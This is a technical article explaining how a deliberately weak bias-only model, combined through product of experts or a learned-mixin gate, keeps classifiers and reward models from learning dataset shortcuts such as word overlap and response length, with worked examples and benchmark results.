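# Combining a bias-only model with a main model: product of experts, learned-mixin, entropy penalties and their use in reward learning

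## The bias expert, the main expert and the test sets

Debiasing with a bias-only model is a way to train a machine-learning model on data that contains a shortcut, a superficial feature of the input that correlates with the correct answer in the training data but has little to do with the task. A model that learns the shortcut scores well on test data from the same source but fails where the feature no longer predicts the answer. The method uses two models. A small one, the bias expert (also called the bias-only model), learns to predict the answer from the shortcut alone. A larger one, the main expert, trains with the bias expert's predictions available, so it gains little by learning the shortcut again. Several groups proposed the approach for language classifiers in 2019. Researchers have since found similar shortcuts in the data for reward models, which score a chatbot's responses during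 its training.

### Two shortcuts

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. It answers "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A crude rule that ignores grammar and answers "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise gets this right. But if the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the rule still answers "entailment", which is wrong.

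McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often the rule holds in MNLI, a large training set for this task. They found 2,158 examples that support it and 261 that contradict it, so it is right in about 89% of the cases it covers. Even the 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model can account for those with a second shortcut (negation means contradiction) while keeping the first. The four models they trained on MNLI, including BERT, then the state of the art, mostly scored below 10% on new pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

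Preference data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Length is a well-known shortcut in these data. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that the longer response was preferred 55.7% of the time in WebGPT (long answers to questions, with human labels), 59.6% in Stack (technical answers, with upvotes as labels) and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic conversations). Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalyzed 29,347 rated responses from more recent data. They found that features such as length, formatting and refusal language were tied to ratings at least as closely as text measures of the qualities raters had been surveyed about, such as factuality. Formatting can also be a shortcut. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found that when only one response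 in a pair had a list-like structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

These regularities are much weaker than the 89% for word overlap, and they vary by dataset. In the preference data analyzed in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones on average, and length alone does not effectively distinguish them. Designers who want to correct for length should therefore first measure how it relates to preference in their own data.

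### Why deleting the feature rarely works

A shortcut is easy to hide from the model when it is a column in a table, but word overlap and length are harder to hide. Word overlap is a relation between two sentences, and deleting the shared words leaves nothing to compare. Any model that reads a response to the end can work out its length. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) brings in a second model because one can usually build a view of the data that contains only the bias, but not a view that contains everything except the bias.

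The feature may also carry information that the task needs. A premise often entails a sentence made of its own words, and a longer answer may be longer because it contains more information. For this reason, Singhal and colleagues, who found evidence of a length shortcut, do not rule out length as a legitimate thing to reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) say more generally in *Reward Bias Substitution* that spurious features are partly informative about quality.

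Removing the feature from the model's internal representation runs into the same difficulty. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, discuss an earlier method that trained an adversary to remove whatever let a model guess the label from the hypothesis alone. The method lost accuracy on the test set meant to be less biased. They attribute this to losing information that the full task requires.

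A better alternative is to add counterexamples to the training data. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) contains pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which share all their words but differ in meaning. Models trained on older paraphrase data scored under 40% on these pairs, and adding PAWS training examples raised that to 85%. This is probably the simpler approach when good counterexamples are easy to produce, as Clark and colleagues acknowledge for two of their own test sets. The two-model approach is for cases where the designer can describe the shortcut but doesn't have many examples where it fails.

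### Training with two models

The designer must first identify the shortcut, because the method does not detect it automatically. For word overlap, Clark and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to five features, including the share of hypothesis words that occur in the premise and whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise. A bias expert for length could use just the two token counts of a pair. The bias expert should be deliberately weak, because if it could solve the task properly, its predictions would steer the main expert away from the task as well as from the shortcut.

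The designer then trains the main expert. The loss on each training example depends on the bias expert's probabilities, but the training updates change only the main expert. Because the bias expert already accounts for what the shortcut can predict, the main expert reduces the loss mostly by learning something else. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues instead train both models at the same time and prevent the bias expert's own loss from changing any parameters the two share. In both versions, the designer discards the bias expert after training and uses only the main expert to make predictions.

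Checking whether this has worked requires a shifted test set, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label as it did in training. The classification studies rely on a few such sets.

| Training data | Task | Shortcut | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Does the premise entail or contradict the hypothesis, or neither? | Shared words suggest entailment | HANS: template-built pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise |
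| MNLI | As above | Telltale words in the hypothesis, such as "not" | MNLI-hard: test pairs that a model reading only the hypothesis gets wrong |
| FEVER | Does the evidence support or refute a claim, or neither? | Telltale phrases in the claim | FEVER-Symmetric: each claim appears with each label |
| QQP | Do two questions from the site Quora ask the same thing? | Shared words suggest yes | PAWS: pairs with nearly the same words, most of them different in meaning |
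| SQuAD | Find the answer to a question in a passage | The answer lies near words from the question | Adversarial SQuAD: the passage gains a distractor sentence that resembles the question |
| TriviaQA-CP | Find the answer to a trivia question | Answers are of the kinds common in training | Questions about a kind of entity (people or places) absent from training |
| VQA-CP v2 | Answer a question about an image | Each type of question has a usual answer | A new split with other usual answers: for "What sport", skiing instead of tennis |

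Scores on these sets are not comparable with one another. McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from 30 templates, with 1,000 examples each, and half of the templates agree with the shortcut. A model that always follows the shortcut therefore scores 50%, so a result of 60% is only 10 points better. On FEVER-Symmetric, a model that relies on cues in the claim does no better than random guessing. PAWS is harsher, because most of its pairs go against the shortcut. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports BERT accuracies of 91.3% on QQP and 32.2% on PAWS. MNLI-hard is milder, because it consists of ordinary MNLI test pairs without those whose label can be guessed from the hypothesis alone.

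### Probabilities, losses and a running example

A classifier with K possible labels first computes K unrestricted numbers z₁, …, z_K, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The log-probability, log p_k, equals the logit z_k minus a constant that all the labels share, so log-probabilities can serve as logits. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding log-probabilities, which is why most formulas for combining two models use the log scale. With two labels, the difference between the logits determines both probabilities. This difference equals the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it back into a probability.

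The usual training loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the correct label. It is zero when the model gives the correct label probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Entropy, H(p) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K), measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one label has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K labels are equally likely.

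A single yes/no question will illustrate every method. Among training questions that look exactly like it, 80% have the answer "yes", so all the evidence, shortcut included, gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. Among all training questions that share its value of the shortcut feature, 70% have the answer "yes", so the shortcut alone gives a probability of 0.7. "Yes" and "no" are assumed to be equally common in the data overall. These figures are invented, and the results calculated from them don't come from any paper.

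On the log-odds scale, with natural logarithms, 0.8 becomes 1.39 and 0.7 becomes 0.85. Ordinary training pushes the model toward 0.8, its population optimum, which is what an unrestricted model would predict after minimizing the loss on unlimited data. On questions of this kind, predicting 0.8 gives an average cross-entropy of 0.500, while a model that used only the shortcut would predict 0.7 and get 0.526. On a shifted test set, 0.8 is no longer justified because it relies partly on the shortcut. The methods differ in what they make the main expert predict instead.

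Reward models fit the same frame through the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents as the standard basis for training them. A reward model r reads a prompt x and a response and returns a single number. The probability that response A beats response B is

P(A beats B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

and training minimizes −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the labeled pairs. This is a two-label softmax with the rewards as logits. Only the margin matters, that is, the difference between the two rewards. One could add any amount that depends on the prompt alone to both rewards without changing a single predicted preference. If "yes" in the running example stands for "A is the better response" and the shortcut is length, then 0.8 corresponds to a margin of 1.39, and the lengths by themselves account for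 a margin of 0.85.

There are four main ways to use the bias expert's 0.7 during training. Product of experts (PoE) multiplies the two models' probabilities, renormalizes them and computes the loss on the result. Learned-mixin, from Clark and colleagues, also forms a product, but a trainable gate sets the bias expert's weight on each example, often with an entropy penalty that discourages the gate from reducing that weight to zero. Debiased focal loss (DFL), from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, leaves the main expert's predictions unchanged and gives an example less weight the better the bias expert predicts its label. Confidence regularization, proposed in *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020), trains the main expert on a teacher model's soft predictions, flattened on examples that the bias expert confidently gets right.

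## Multiplying the two predictions: product of experts

Geoffrey Hinton introduced product of experts (PoE) in 2002 as a general way to combine models, and several groups adapted it to shortcuts in 2019. If p holds the main expert's probabilities for the K labels and b holds the bias expert's, the combined prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b),

or, for each label, p̂_k = p_k b_k / (p₁b₁ + … + p_K b_K).

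Suppose the main expert gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the bias expert gives it 0.7. The products are 0.42 for "yes" and 0.12 for "no", and renormalizing them gives "yes" a probability of 0.78. Training minimizes −log p̂_y, the cross-entropy of the combined prediction.

### The argument from Bayes' rule

Clark and colleagues justify the product by splitting an input into the shortcut features s and the remaining evidence r. The sign ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every label c", and renormalizing removes that factor.

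1. Bayes' rule, with r fixed throughout, gives P(c | s, r) ∝ P(c | r) · P(s | c, r).
2. If s and r are conditionally independent given the label, r drops out of the last factor, which leaves P(c | r) · P(s | c).
3. Bayes' rule turns P(s | c) into P(c | s) · P(s) / P(c).
4. P(s) is the same for every label, so P(c | s, r) ∝ P(c | r) · P(c | s) / P(c).

The bias expert estimates P(c | s), and training fits the product to P(c | s, r). This leaves the main expert to estimate P(c | r), the prediction from everything except the shortcut.

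The PoE formula omits the division by P(c), the class prior. Clark and colleagues justify the omission differently for each kind of task. The labels in MNLI are equally common, so the prior makes no difference. In question answering the labels are positions in a passage, and their bias expert could not easily learn a prior over those. In visual question answering they wanted to remove the prior anyway. In other tasks the omission can matter. If 60% of all answers in the running example were "yes", the remaining evidence alone would give "yes" a probability of 0.72, but the main expert would still learn 0.63, the value for equally common answers.

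Conditional independence is the stronger assumption. It requires, for example, that among pairs labeled "entailment", those with high word overlap resemble the others in every other respect. Real text probably violates this to some extent. Clark and colleagues built a synthetic dataset on which the violation makes PoE overcorrect, and they added a gate for this reason.

### What the main expert learns from each example

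In ordinary training, the derivative of the loss with respect to the main expert's logit z_k is p_k − 1 for the correct label and p_k for any other. PoE only replaces p with p̂:

∂(−log p̂_y)/∂z_k = p̂_k − [k = y],

where the bracket is 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. Take a two-label example on which the main expert is undecided, at 0.5. If the bias expert is undecided too, p̂ equals p and the correct label's logit gets the usual upward push of 0.5. If the bias expert gives the correct label 0.99, the combined prediction is already 0.99 and the push shrinks to 0.01. If it gives the correct label only 0.01, the push grows to 0.99.

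The gradient therefore vanishes where the bias expert is confidently right, unless the main expert favours another label strongly enough to pull the product away from the correct one. Where the bias expert is confidently wrong, the main expert keeps learning even after it predicts the correct label. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) shows that the main expert can still receive sizeable updates at a logit of 5, where its own probability for the correct label is above 0.99. The paper uses a small general-purpose language model as the bias expert, instead of one restricted to a known shortcut. Among MNLI's training examples, this model was confidently right on many, uncertain on many and confidently wrong on many. The confidently wrong examples matter most because they teach the main expert not to follow the shortcut.

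He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, rewrite the loss in a way that makes the effect easier to see. Apart from a term that the main expert cannot influence, it is

−log p_y + log(p₁b₁ + … + p_K b_K).

The first part is ordinary cross-entropy. The second is a penalty that grows when the main expert puts its probability on the same labels as the bias expert.

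The method needs some training examples on which the shortcut fails. He et al. tested this by adding the name of a label to the start of each hypothesis. They controlled how often the name was correct in training and made it random in testing. When it was correct in 90% of training examples, ordinary models lost about 20 points of accuracy, while the debiased models lost at most about 5. At 100%, the bias expert is right about every training example, so the gradient is zero everywhere and the main expert learns nothing. They conclude that more data is needed in this case.

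### The population optimum

The formula also determines what an unrestricted main expert predicts after training on unlimited data. Cross-entropy is lowest when the combined prediction p̂ equals the true probabilities P(label | x). The bias expert is fixed, so the main expert has to supply whatever turns b into P(label | x):

p_k ∝ P(k | x) / b_k.

In the running example, the probability of "yes" is 0.8 given all the evidence and 0.7 given the shortcut alone. Dividing gives 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 for "yes" and 0.2/0.3 = 0.67 for "no", which renormalize to 0.63 and 0.37. On the log-odds scale this is a subtraction, 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54, and for a reward model the same subtraction would apply to the margin. If the independence assumption holds and the bias expert's 0.7 is accurate, the remaining evidence supports a probability of exactly 0.63 for "yes".

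Dividing by b_k also requires the bias expert to assign every label a nonzero probability. In visual question answering it sometimes assigned zero, so Clark and colleagues added a small learned amount to its probabilities.

### When the bias expert is overconfident

Suppose the bias expert outputs 0.9 on questions where the shortcut justifies only 0.7. The division now gives 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 for "yes" and 0.2/0.1 = 2 for "no", so the main expert's probability of "yes" falls to 0.31. It answers "no", although 80% of such questions in the training data have the answer "yes" and the evidence without the shortcut also favors "yes". The formula gives these values for a range of bias experts:

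| Bias expert's probability of "yes" | Main expert's optimal probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 (accurate) | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 |

An underconfident bias expert leaves part of the shortcut in the main expert, and an overconfident one can reverse the main expert's answer. In *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) prove a theorem about each case, assuming two equally common labels.

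The bias expert's calibration error is the gap between the probability it gives a label and how often that label occurs among examples given the same probability. Debiasing success is the share of examples on which the main expert gives the answer that the non-shortcut evidence supports. According to one theorem, once the calibration error exceeds a threshold, any further increase lowers this share. The threshold is lower when the non-shortcut evidence leaves the label uncertain. Calibration should therefore matter more in language inference, where people often disagree about the label, than in recognizing animals in photographs.

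The other theorem concerns accuracy on data like the training data. The main expert's answer differs from the best available one exactly when the bias expert gives that best answer a higher probability than all the evidence together does. In the running example, all the evidence together gives the best answer a probability of 0.8, so a bias expert that gives it 0.7 does no harm, but one that gives it 0.9 reverses the main expert's answer. A reversal is not always a mistake. If "yes" had a probability of 0.6 given all the evidence, and the bias expert accurately gave it 0.7 based on the shortcut alone, the remaining evidence would favor "no", and the main expert should answer "no". The method therefore inherently loses some accuracy on ordinary test data.

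Xiong and colleagues calibrate the trained bias expert before training the main expert, and they try two techniques. Temperature scaling divides the bias expert's logits by a single number fitted to the data, which changes its confidence but never its top answer. A temperature of about 2.6, for example, would turn a probability of 0.9 into 0.7. Dirichlet calibration fits a linear transformation of the log-probabilities, which is more flexible and can also change the top answer.

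With BERT as the main expert, plain PoE scored an average of 68.1% on HANS over five runs. Temperature scaling raised this to 69.1% and Dirichlet calibration to 70.7%. On the original version of FEVER-Symmetric, the scores were 62.0%, 63.3% and 65.9%, respectively. The larger gains from Dirichlet calibration are hard to attribute to calibration alone, because it also made the bias experts more accurate, raising the word-overlap expert's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%. Temperature scaling is a cleaner test, but its one-point gain on HANS is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was about three points. For image classification, Xiong and colleagues found no consistent improvement, which they attribute to the greater certainty of image labels.

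The evidence for the theorem about ordinary accuracy is more direct. In an experiment on MNLI that varied the temperature, the main expert's accuracy on ordinary test data rose as the bias expert became less confident. Checking calibration takes little work and needs no shifted test set, so it seems worth doing even if the expected gain is small.

### Training the bias expert beforehand or alongside

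Clark et al., He et al., and Sanh et al. all train the bias expert first and then freeze it. Karimi Mahabadi et al. train both models together, which they consider more convenient because it takes a single run. Their two models can share a sentence encoder, the part of the network that turns text into vectors. Training the encoder on the bias expert's own loss would push it to represent the shortcut well, so they don't use that loss to update the encoder.

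In joint training, the bias expert is still close to uniform early on, so p̂ is close to p and the main expert's gradient is almost the same as it would be without debiasing. The main expert may learn the shortcut then and have to unlearn it later. A frozen bias expert provides its full correction from the first step, and the designer can inspect and calibrate it beforehand. Xiong and colleagues limit their analysis to two-stage methods because the bias expert's influence is hard to quantify when both models change together.

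The results do not show a clear difference between two-stage and joint PoE. With BERT on HANS, Clark and colleagues raised accuracy from 62.40% to 67.92% using two-stage PoE, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues raised it from 61.88% to 66.31% using joint PoE. The two groups gave their bias experts somewhat different features, and Clark and colleagues report high variance between runs.

### DRiFt and RUBi

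He and colleagues' method, DRiFt ("debias by residual fitting"), adds the two models' raw logits and trains the main expert to supply what the bias expert's logits lack. DRiFt is equivalent to PoE because a model's logits differ from its log-probabilities only by an amount that is the same for every label, which cancels in the softmax.

Their experiments show how much the choice of bias expert matters. One bias expert was a bag-of-words model, which uses the words of both sentences but not their order. Words carry much of a sentence's meaning, so this model captures part of the task as well as the shortcut. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell only from 84.5% to 82.1% when they trained it with this bias expert. An older, simpler main expert that also ignores word order fell from 72.2% to 56.3%, because it had little information beyond what the bias expert already used.

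*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for visual question answering that resembles PoE but multiplies logits instead of probabilities. The bias expert reads only the question and outputs a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer. The main expert's logits are then multiplied by this mask. In the paper's example, a question about the color of a banana gets a mask of 0.8 for "yellow" and less for other colors. The mask lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06 if the banana is yellow and raises it from 0.69 to 1.20 if it is green. The two experts are trained jointly, and as in the method of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, the question-only loss does not update the shared question encoder.

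Multiplying the main expert's logits by a mask has a disadvantage that PoE avoids. For a given mask, the training loss does not determine what the main expert will predict alone. Suppose the mask values are 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", and the ideal combined probability of "yes" is 0.8. A main expert with logits of −0.32 for "yes" and −5.36 for "no" produces this probability, and so does one with logits of 3.97 and 4.64. Without the mask, the first gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 and the second gives it 0.34.

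RUBi nevertheless worked well on the task it was designed for, raising accuracy on VQA-CP v2 from 38.46% to 47.11%, mostly through yes/no questions. In the experiments of Clark and colleagues, PoE raised a different model's accuracy only from 39.18% to 39.93%. On text, however, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found that RUBi helped far less than PoE, adding 1.1 points on FEVER-Symmetric and nothing on HANS. The bias experts may explain part of this reversal, since RUBi's takes the whole question as input, while the one Clark and colleagues used for images gets only the question's type.

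Models that process images or video still learn to answer from the text alone. According to *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning a video model left its accuracy on one benchmark unchanged but raised its accuracy without the video by 17.0 points. This happened even though the training data had been filtered to remove questions answerable without the video.

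### Measured gains

In fact verification, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used PoE with a bias expert that reads only the claim. This raised BERT's accuracy on FEVER-Symmetric from 56.49% to 66.25% without lowering it on the ordinary development set. They also trained on SNLI, an older inference dataset based on image captions, and tested on SNLI-hard, its counterpart to MNLI-hard. BERT gained 1.6 points (80.53% to 82.15%). InferSent, an older and weaker model, gained 4.8 (68.91% to 73.69%) but lost accuracy on the ordinary test set. In question answering, Clark and colleagues report gains of up to 4.6 points on Adversarial SQuAD and up to 3.2 on TriviaQA-CP.

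Training against one shortcut does not reliably protect against another. When Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used a hypothesis-only bias expert on MNLI, accuracy on HANS fell by 1.5 points, because that expert does not capture word overlap. PoE can handle several shortcuts by adding one log b term for each. With experts for both shortcuts, the main expert gained 6.2 points on HANS and 1.1 on the hard MNLI pairs. But the shortcuts should be distinct. If two bias experts both output 0.7 because of the same cue, the formula corrects for it twice, and the main expert's output drops from 0.63 to 0.42.

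*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) uses the name for a different method. It trains a small model on SNLI by weighting each example by about 1/c^1.5, where c is the highest probability that a hypothesis-only model gives to any label, and it never multiplies the two models' predictions. The weight depends on the input and not on whether the hypothesis-only model is right. Two questions with the same shortcut value and opposite answers therefore count equally, and the population optimum in the running example stays at 0.8. Any debiasing has to come from the weights making a model of limited capacity fit some inputs more closely than others.

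Mathew reports that accuracy barely changed, from 89.30% to 89.10%, while agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. A perfect classifier would agree with the hypothesis-only model as often as that model is right, but the paper gives two figures for that model's accuracy, 57.7% and 45.8%, so it is unclear how much of the original agreement was due to the shortcut. The paper also gives little support for using a strength of 1.5, because it labels its comparison of different strengths as simulated. The study therefore provides only weak evidence about weighting, and it provides no evidence about PoE.

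### The case for the plain product

The strongest argument for PoE is that the main expert cannot turn off the bias expert. The bias expert's log-probabilities always enter the sum with a weight of one, so the main expert can lower the loss only by changing its own predictions. A learned gate adds another way to lower it, and Xiong and colleagues point out that learned-mixin loses the known optimum for this reason.

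With PoE, a designer can work out in advance what the main expert should predict. If it predicts something else, the designer can check the bias expert's calibration, the omitted class prior and the independence assumption. The basic method also has no strength setting to tune, which helps when tuning would require a shifted test set that the designer doesn't have.

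## Letting the model decide how far to trust the bias expert: learned-mixin

Product of experts (PoE) gives the bias expert the same weight on every example, although a shortcut can be reliable on some inputs and useless on others. In visual question answering, a bias expert that receives only the opening words "Is this a" will answer "no", because that is the usual answer to such questions in the training data. "No" is a reasonable guess for "Is this a black bear?", but it doesn't answer "Is this a photo or painting?". The main expert receives the whole question and could distinguish these cases, but PoE gives it no way to reduce the bias expert's weight. It can only compensate for the bad guess by shifting its own prediction, and that shift remains after the designer discards the bias expert.

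Clark and colleagues added the gate in learned-mixin for this reason.

### The gated product

The combined prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b),

so each label's probability is proportional to p_k · b_k^g(x). A gate of 1 gives PoE, and a gate of 0 gives ordinary training. Values in between soften the bias expert's prediction, and values above 1 sharpen it. In the running example, the bias expert's 0.7 counts as 0.60 with a gate of 0.5 and as 0.84 with a gate of 2.

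The main expert's last hidden layer supplies the input to the gate. This layer is a vector h, from which the main expert also computes its logits. The gate is

g(x) = softplus(w · h), with softplus(a) = log(1 + e^a),

where w is a vector of weights that training adjusts together with the rest of the main expert. Softplus is always positive. It approaches 0 when a is very negative and is close to a itself when a is large.

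A negative gate would reverse the bias expert's prediction. With a gate of −1, the 0.7 for "yes" would count as 0.3, and the main expert would need to predict 0.90 to bring the combined prediction up to 0.8. The main expert would then rely on the shortcut more than a model trained without debiasing.

The gate works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input instead of one for the whole dataset, because multiplying the bias expert's logits by a gate of 1/T is the same as dividing them by a temperature T. The temperature of 2.6 that turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.7 corresponds to a gate of 0.38. Like a temperature, a positive gate never changes the bias expert's top answer.

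With two labels, the derivative of the loss with respect to the gate is

−(1 − p̂_y) · log(b_y / (1 − b_y)).

Training therefore raises the gate on examples where the bias expert favors the correct label and lowers it where the bias expert favors the wrong one. Because the gate uses the same weights w for every input, it cannot follow each label individually. It becomes large for the kinds of input on which the bias expert is usually right, provided the hidden layer distinguishes them.

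### Three synthetic datasets

To test the gate under controlled conditions, Clark and colleagues added artificial shortcuts to MNLI. They started each hypothesis with a token, "0", "1" or "2", each standing for one of the three labels. The bias expert receives only this token. The main expert is a recurrent network of a type that predates BERT.

- **Indicator:** the token names the correct label in 80% of training examples.
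- **Excluder:** the token names the correct label in only 3% of training examples, so it usually rules out one of the three labels.
- **Dependent:** a second token, at the end of the hypothesis, shows whether the first is informative. In 80% of examples the last token is "0" and the first names the correct label with 90% probability. In the other 20% the last token is "1" and the first is random.

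In the shifted test sets the first token is random. The table gives accuracy on the shifted set, followed by accuracy on a test set with the same shortcut as the training data. "Reweighting" means ordinary training with each example weighted by 1 − b_y, where b_y is the bias expert's probability of the correct label.

| Dataset | No debiasing | Reweighting | PoE | Learned-mixin | Trained with random tokens (upper bound) |
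|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 69.36 / 86.49 | 75.44 / 82.74 | 76.27 / 81.32 | 76.29 / 81.35 | 78.94 / 78.94 |
| Excluder | 68.06 / 83.56 | 70.36 / 83.29 | 77.33 / 80.41 | 77.80 / 78.86 | 78.94 / 78.94 |
| Dependent | 63.23 / 87.90 | 69.81 / 85.50 | 71.85 / 84.98 | 75.75 / 77.70 | 78.86 / 78.86 |

On Indicator, where the token is equally reliable everywhere, the gate makes almost no difference. PoE and learned-mixin score within 0.1 points of each other on both test sets.

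Excluder shows a weakness of reweighting. The bias expert can rule out one label but cannot choose between the other two, so it gives the correct label a probability of about 0.5 on almost every example. Almost all examples therefore get the same weight, and reweighting changes training little. We can estimate the effect roughly from the design of the datasets, assuming that the bias expert is accurate and splits the remaining probability evenly. Examples with a misleading token make up 20% of the data in Indicator and receive 53% of the total weight. In Excluder, they make up 3% of the data and receive under 6% of the weight. PoE avoids this problem because it corrects the prediction for each label separately, including the label that the token rules out.

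Dependent breaks the independence assumption behind PoE. The bias expert doesn't receive the last token, so it averages over both values of that token and gives the label named by the first token a probability of about 79%. This is too high when the last token is "1", because the first token is then random. The main expert does receive the last token, and it learns to subtract the bias expert's contribution from its own output. On these examples, PoE gave the named label an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would give it 33%. If the sentences contained no evidence, the optimum would be lower still, at about 6%.

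PoE also makes the opposite error. When the last token is "0", the named label is correct 90% of the time, but the bias expert gives it a probability of only 79%. By the same calculation, again without evidence from the sentences, the main expert gives the named label 55% instead of 33%. This may explain why PoE still scores 13 points higher when the shortcut works than when it doesn't. The gap for learned-mixin is 2 points.

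With learned-mixin, the named label received an average of 34.5%. The gate was 0.00 when the first token was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise, so the model had learned to use the last token to determine when to switch off the bias expert.

This dataset suits the gate unusually well because a single token in the main expert's input indicates exactly when the shortcut works. A designer who knew about that token could have included it in the bias expert's input too, and PoE would then have been adequate. The gate is useful when the designer knows the shortcut but not the conditions under which it holds.

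### Visual question answering

On VQA-CP v2, the bias expert received only the question type, one of 65 categories based on the question's first few words. Learned-mixin reached 48.69% accuracy, compared with 39.93% for PoE and 40.06% for reweighting. Two earlier methods that trained against an adversary had reached 41.17% and 42.33%. VQA-CP has weaknesses as a benchmark, so the nine-point gain may overstate how much better the model uses images.

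The gate values are informative in their own right. Clark and colleagues compared them with the bias expert's expected accuracy on each test question, which is the average score of its possible answers, weighted by the probabilities it gives them. The rank correlation was 0.77. Differences between question types could account for some of this, but their examples from the training data show that the gate also varies within a type:

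| Question | Correct answer | Bias expert's top answer | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this a black bear? | No | No | 4.65 |
| Is this a photo or painting? | Painting | No | 0.00 |
| How many animals? | 2 | 2 | 5.61 |
| How many birds? | 17 | 2 | 0.17 |
| What kind of food is in the box? | Pizza | Pizza | 0.06 |

A gate of 4.65 is large enough to sharpen a probability of 0.7 to 0.98. The pizza question shows that the gate can also be low when the bias expert is right.

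### Crude bias experts

A bias expert is deliberately simple, so it will often be wrong about when its shortcut applies. The main expert has to compensate for those errors under PoE, but under learned-mixin the gate can do so instead, and the designer discards the gate along with the bias expert after training. This is the best argument for learned-mixin, and two studies of question answering found large effects that support it.

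Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Look at the First Sentence*, trained models on the 28,263 SQuAD questions whose answers lie in the first sentence of the passage. They tested the models on the full development set, where most answers lie elsewhere. The bias expert was a rule that favored every word of the first sentence equally. It could not find the answer within that sentence, so the main expert still had to learn to do that. The scores below are F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers.

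| Main expert | No debiasing | PoE | Learned-mixin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 27.92 | 28.36 | 62.84 |
| BERT | 37.48 | 42.24 | 81.64 |
| XLNet | 45.27 | 56.43 | 79.16 |

BERT scored 85.06 when trained on the same number of randomly chosen questions, so learned-mixin recovered most of the lost performance. The gate averaged 7.42 for BERT.

The average gate of 7.42 suggests that much of the gain came simply from strengthening a bias expert that was far too weak. Ko and colleagues set the expert's log-score to 1 for words in the first sentence and 0 for all others. Under PoE, a word in the first sentence therefore counts as only e¹ = 2.7 times as likely to be the answer as a word elsewhere, even though every training answer is in the first sentence. A gate of 7.42 raises the ratio to about 1,700. Multiplying the expert's scores by a constant of about 7 might have worked nearly as well as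 a gate that varies by input. On the full training set, where answers are spread over the whole passage, neither method made a noticeable difference (88.63 without debiasing, 88.87 with PoE and 88.44 with learned-mixin).

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, studied another shortcut in the same dataset, the distance between the answer and the nearest word that also occurs in the question. In one experiment they trained BERT only on answers directly next to such a shared word, and compared two bias experts. One was a fixed rule that gave equal probability to every word next to a shared word. The other was a BERT model that could see only which words were shared. On answers at least three words after the nearest shared word, the F1 scores were as follows:

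| Bias expert | No debiasing | PoE | Learned-mixin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 65.62 | 60.44 | 73.42 |
| Trained model | 65.62 | 72.41 | 73.76 |

With the fixed rule, PoE was worse than no debiasing, while learned-mixin gained almost eight points. With the trained bias expert, the two methods were only about a point apart. The gate therefore helped mainly by compensating for a poor bias expert, and using a better expert achieved nearly the same result.

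A more extreme case comes from training only on answers that follow a shared word and testing on answers directly before one. PoE with the fixed rule scored 25.23, compared with 71.62 without debiasing and 72.35 with learned-mixin. However, the rule printed for this training set favors words before a shared word, even though the training answers come after one. If the experiment used that rule, PoE trained the main expert to avoid the positions where the test answers are. Learned-mixin avoided this drop, but its score was close to that of ordinary training, as one would expect if the gate gave the bias expert little weight.

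### Alternatives to a learned gate

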